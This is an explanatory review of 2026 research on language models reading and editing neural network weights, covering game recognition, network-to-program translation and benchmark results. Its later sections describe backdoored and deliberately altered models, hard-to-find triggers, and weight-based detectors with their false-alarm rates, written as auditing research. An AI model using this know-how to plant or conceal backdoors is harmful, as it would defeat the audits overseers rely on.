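Earlier research predicted a single number from a network's weights. According to *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), Unterthiner and others showed in 2020 that statistics of the weights can predict a network's accuracy with an R² of at least 0.98, without running it on any data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field that grew from such methods. But the early results come from small networks, and an accuracy score doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong or what it has learned to do.

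### Reading raw numbers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, can read weights without special training. The paper uses the term weight-space programming for reading, editing and writing weights by reasoning about what each part of a network computes.

The simplest test used four networks trained to play small versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 board. Astra received all 17,253 weights of one network in a prompt and had to name that network's game in a single reply, without tools. It named all four games correctly.

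Other experiments gave Astra more help. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, listed what each one allowed:

| Task | Weights | Python allowed | Network run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | No | No, but Astra saw one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
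| Write networks for three games | 20,000 | No | No | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Name a small language model's training language and copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Yes | Up to 50 batches | Beat trained networks |
| Tell which of two language models flatters its users | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
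| Improve a language model at maths | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 batches | Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra read raw numbers in its prompt only for the games, the shapes and the car. In every test on a language model, it wrote programs to analyse the weights. For example, it found the copying heads by multiplying weight matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had done.

The number of trials was also small. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that someone guessing which of two models flatters its users would have a one-in-eight chance of being right three times out of three.

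The maths result attracted the most attention, but Astra ran the model to get it, so it is not an example of predicting behaviour without running a model. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. Astra ran it on practice problems, found a direction in its hidden states associated with the repetition, and changed 0.016% of the weights to counteract it. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of steering. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports the same effect from changing an eighth as many weights, using a standard optimisation method that took about a minute per run.

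### Why the games were easy to recognise

The first layer of a game network corresponds closely to the board. For each of the 100 cells, the network receives five numbers for different kinds of information, such as the position of the agent or of obstacles. A separate weight connects each number to each of 32 units, so the first layer contains 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights. The prompt labelled the inputs, so Astra could match each of these weights to a cell and a kind of information.

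Weights for inputs that never occur in training stay small, like the embeddings of unused tokens. In Breakout, "agent in the top row" never occurs because the paddle stays in the bottom row. Suppose a toy version has two units, and a bottom cell ends up with the weights 0.6 and −0.8 while a top cell keeps 0.03 and 0.04. These weight vectors have lengths 1 and 0.05. If we colour each cell by the length of its weight vector, the paddle's path appears as a bright line along the bottom of the board.

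In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) draws such maps with three lines of Python and argues that a person could recognise at least three of the four games from them. Astra had the harder task of working out the picture from a list of numbers without running code. It showed a related ability in *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026). Given the colour values of an image as plain numbers, without its width or height, Astra correctly guessed that the image was a jack of spades.

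### A replication with new games

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts, three for each network. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

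To find out how much the models could learn beyond the board's layout, the researchers trained networks on three other games and asked Astra about each one three times.

- In Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine holes, and the agent hits them by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time, but thought the agent collected moles by stepping on them.
- In a reversed version of Space Invaders, the agent is a falling asteroid that must hit a spaceship while dodging its shots. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row. It never noticed that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger.
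- In a shooting game, the agent stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one attempt, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the agent, since it never leaves the row. In the other two, it thought the agent was catching the targets.

Astra recovered the positions of objects in every attempt but mostly missed the rules. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network had trained for less time and used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was probably not just recalling the game's usual layout. But the positions alone leave out much of what someone would need to predict the network's moves.

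### When the answer comes from familiarity

A language model may rely more on what it has read about common networks when a network's inputs have no labels or spatial layout. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that play Atari games using the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The model named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, but never recognised Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it read the weights to find the bytes with the largest ones, then named the game by matching those bytes to memory maps it remembered from training.

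Kundu also gave four networks for simple control tasks the same number of inputs and outputs, so that their shape would not reveal the task. This shape happened to match LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts but was right in only seven. When Kundu asked which language three small language models were trained on, Claude said "English" all 15 times, although only one had learned English and the others had learned Python and Japanese in Roman letters. But Claude identified the main copying head in all 15 attempts and recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained.

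*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a model was reading a network's weights or recalling the usual order of its outputs by changing that order. The network classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have a standard order. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly noticed that the output weights fell into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. After Ahmed moved the vehicles to different positions, Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes by the standard order, and all its interpretations of pairs were wrong.

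Even when Ahmed shuffled the weights, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. A correct answer about a familiar dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model inferred it from the weights.

### Turning a network back into a program

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether a model could work out everything a network does. They asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a Breakout network, which Astra had written, into Python code. The models had the game's rules and source code and could analyse the weights with Python, but they were told not to run the network or any of its layers.

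Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models had found that two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. They also found that the bricks don't affect the network's moves. In a further test, neither model was given any information about the game, and their programs still reproduced the network's outputs for every board situation.

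This is a prediction of a network's full behaviour from its weights alone, but the network was unusually easy to read. Astra had designed a strategy and translated it into weights, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Most of the network's units act like on/off switches. In a network trained on the game with reinforcement learning, nearly all weights are nonzero, with a typical size of 0.08.

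Many trained networks may not contain a short program. When Astra wrote a network to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no simple rules, the network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. The successful translation therefore doesn't show that anyone could translate a network trained on images or text.

### Finding altered language models

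Takehi and colleagues suggested that models could find hidden problems in other models without running them. Goworek and colleagues tried this with small language models, some of which they had altered to misbehave. Astra could read the weight files but could not run any code.

Given a pair of models, Astra picked out the altered one every time when the harmful examples had been part of the whole training run, and less reliably when they came in a short extra phase at the end. In the second case, the altered model was the normal one plus many small changes, so there was less to detect. In another test, where the unwanted behaviour appeared only in response to a keyword, it did no better than chance.

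Astra never correctly described what an altered model did or what triggered the behaviour. It sometimes identified the right model for the wrong reason. An auditor could use such a result to decide which model to examine more closely, but not to predict how it will behave.

### Access to weights and the ability to compute

A model that reads weights may fail because the information is missing or because it can't do the necessary calculations. Kabra and colleagues separated these two causes by training Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, to simulate tiny transformers. Each tiny transformer had one layer and about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings, and sorted inputs of four tokens into ten classes. Qwen was given the rows of the weight matrices as vectors, with a different transformer at every training step so that it couldn't memorise the answers.

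Qwen first learned to multiply a matrix by a vector. Its accuracy stayed near chance level, 10%, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%. But when it had to simulate a whole MLP in one forward pass, its accuracy stopped rising at 45%. The MLP adds its result to the vector it receives, so the output often resembles the input. A classifier that used only the input vector and ignored the MLP's weights reached 45.1%, and Qwen had apparently learned the same shortcut.

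The researchers then split the simulation into five steps. In each step, Qwen multiplied one weight matrix by a vector, and ordinary code did the rest, including non-linear functions, normalisation and additions. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. Qwen had access to the weights in both versions, so the obstacle had been chaining several calculations in one pass.

In the successful version, Qwen and the code carried out the same operations as a forward pass, with more than a million times as much arithmetic. This shows that a language model can use weights correctly, but not that it can predict a result with less work than a forward pass.

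In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) found a similar limit in GPT-6 Astra. They hid a relationship in simulated patient data, such as a risk of death that rises once a laboratory value passes 6, and trained networks to predict deaths from the data. Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights, but in only 4 of 6 on networks with 3,457. In the failed attempts, Astra wrote that it could not do all the calculations it had planned. It instead worked out how the network behaves near one typical patient and generalized that pattern to all patients.

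With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. Astra could run the network with either version of the tool, and in this experiment seeing the weights added nothing once it could test inputs. The experiment doesn't show how well Astra would have done with only the weights and a calculator.

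### Looking for backdoors

Access to the weights matters more when testing inputs is unlikely to reveal a problem. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as the year 2024 in the experiment by Hubinger and others. Kabra and colleagues mention 2024 work by Draguns and others, who built backdoors whose triggers no efficient method can find.

Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen to answer questions about a network's weights, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" The networks it trained on had harmless defects but no backdoors. They then combined the answers to 13 questions into a score and tested how well it distinguished 50 normal networks from 50 with backdoors. The AUROC was 0.93 for one common type of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four types, some of which the researchers had designed to be hard to detect.

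A fixed formula based on the weights did slightly better than Qwen on the common type of backdoor, scoring 0.93 against Qwen's 0.89 in the mixed test. But on a much fainter version of the same backdoor, the formula scored only 0.45, while Qwen scored 0.77. Unlike the formula, Qwen still works fairly well when the type of backdoor changes.

The method raises too many false alarms for practical use. When it catches 94% of networks with the common type of backdoor, it also flags 20% of normal networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one. The method detects unusual patterns in the weights, not the backdoor itself, so it doesn't reveal the trigger. Kabra and colleagues have not shown that it works on larger networks.

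### When the weights determine the answer

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on a much wider range of problems. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks that involve writing, changing or analysing small networks. Astra could write Python programs and run a network up to 50 times per problem, but it could not train anything. It solved 1,218 of 1,461 problems (83%), including 570 without running the network.

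The table groups the problems by what determines the correct answer. The last column includes only tasks whose answer is a fact about a network, such as its largest possible output, the location of a fault or whether two networks always give the same output.

| What determines the answer | All problems solved | Questions about a network solved |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 64 of 64 |
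| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 119 of 132 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra can't see | 514 of 742 | 97 of 183 |

In one type of problem, Astra had to predict when a network's outputs would start to repeat, which the weights alone determine. The network contains six counters, each of which restarts after a fixed number of steps. If one counter restarts every 4 steps and another every 6, both are back at the start after 12. With six counters and longer cycles, the answer can be more than ten trillion steps, while a permitted run covers only 1,024. Astra read the length of each cycle from the weights and calculated the answer using a classical theorem about remainders. It solved all 20 such problems without running the network. For these networks, working from the weights takes far less computation than running them until the outputs repeat.

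Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved networks with trained weights. In 228 failures, the answer also depended on data Astra had not seen. In one type of problem, for example, Astra had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy. It solved only 2 of the 27 problems where the results were 3 to 6 percentage points from the required level. Weight statistics may separate good networks from bad ones, but predicting small differences in accuracy is much harder.

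Trained weights can contain information about the training data, so prediction can be possible without access to that data. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier to photographs with some of their colour values missing, without seeing any photographs. One of the classifier's layers had stored how much the outputs of 96 image filters varied during training. Astra used these numbers to work out how neighbouring colour values vary together, and then to estimate the missing values. It solved 49 of 50 problems.

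Many failures came from assumptions that Astra didn't check. In one task, it had to merge pairs of similar dog or cat breeds into single classes by rewriting the last layer of a classifier. It usually averaged the weights of the two breeds. A toy example shows why this fails. Suppose a photograph of breed A produces the state (1, 0):

| Class | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 |
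| C | (3, 1) | 3 |
| A or B, using the average | (2, 2) | 2 |
| A or B, using the larger weight in each position | (4, 4) | 4 |

If the weights are averaged, the network assigns the photograph to C. Taking the larger weight works better because the numbers in the state are never negative, so the merged class scores at least as high as either breed. Astra's own answers failed on all ten networks in this test, while taking the larger weight worked on eight. When the researchers told Astra that the numbers are never negative, it found this rule itself.

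The overall score of 83% depends on the choice of tasks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gradually made tasks harder to find where Astra began to fail. They also excluded 149 failures on problems for which nobody had demonstrated a permitted solution. Counting those failures would lower the score to 76%. The trained networks had at most about 400,000 weights, and none of them was a language model.

### Older and newer models

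Language models have only recently become able to read weights. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer, "Freeway", for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right.

Smaller open models can sometimes interpret weights too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) ran the game test on a laptop, and the model recognised Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after 46 to 65 minutes each. In the larger test by Goworek and colleagues, the same model was right in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) when the weights were shuffled. The three successes on the laptop could therefore give a misleading impression of how reliable the model is.

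Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani compared Astra with seven other models on 30 WEBench problems. Nine of the problems involved networks whose weights a program had written, and 15 depended on unseen photographs.

| Model | All 30 problems | Program-written weights | Unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 97% | 9 of 9 | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 9 of 9 | 8 of 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 9 of 9 | 4 of 15 |
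| ChatGPT Sol 6.1 | 57% | 9 of 9 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 9 of 9 | 1 of 15 |

The three open models solved at most 20% of the problems, although one of them often didn't follow the required answer format. The comparison is unfair to GPT-6 Astra, because the researchers chose problems on which it had done worst and didn't give it a second attempt. It had solved 59% of all problems in the same ten tasks. Still, Astra 6.2 solved 16 of the 17 problems that GPT-6 Astra had failed, so the weights and the permitted runs contained enough information to solve most of them.
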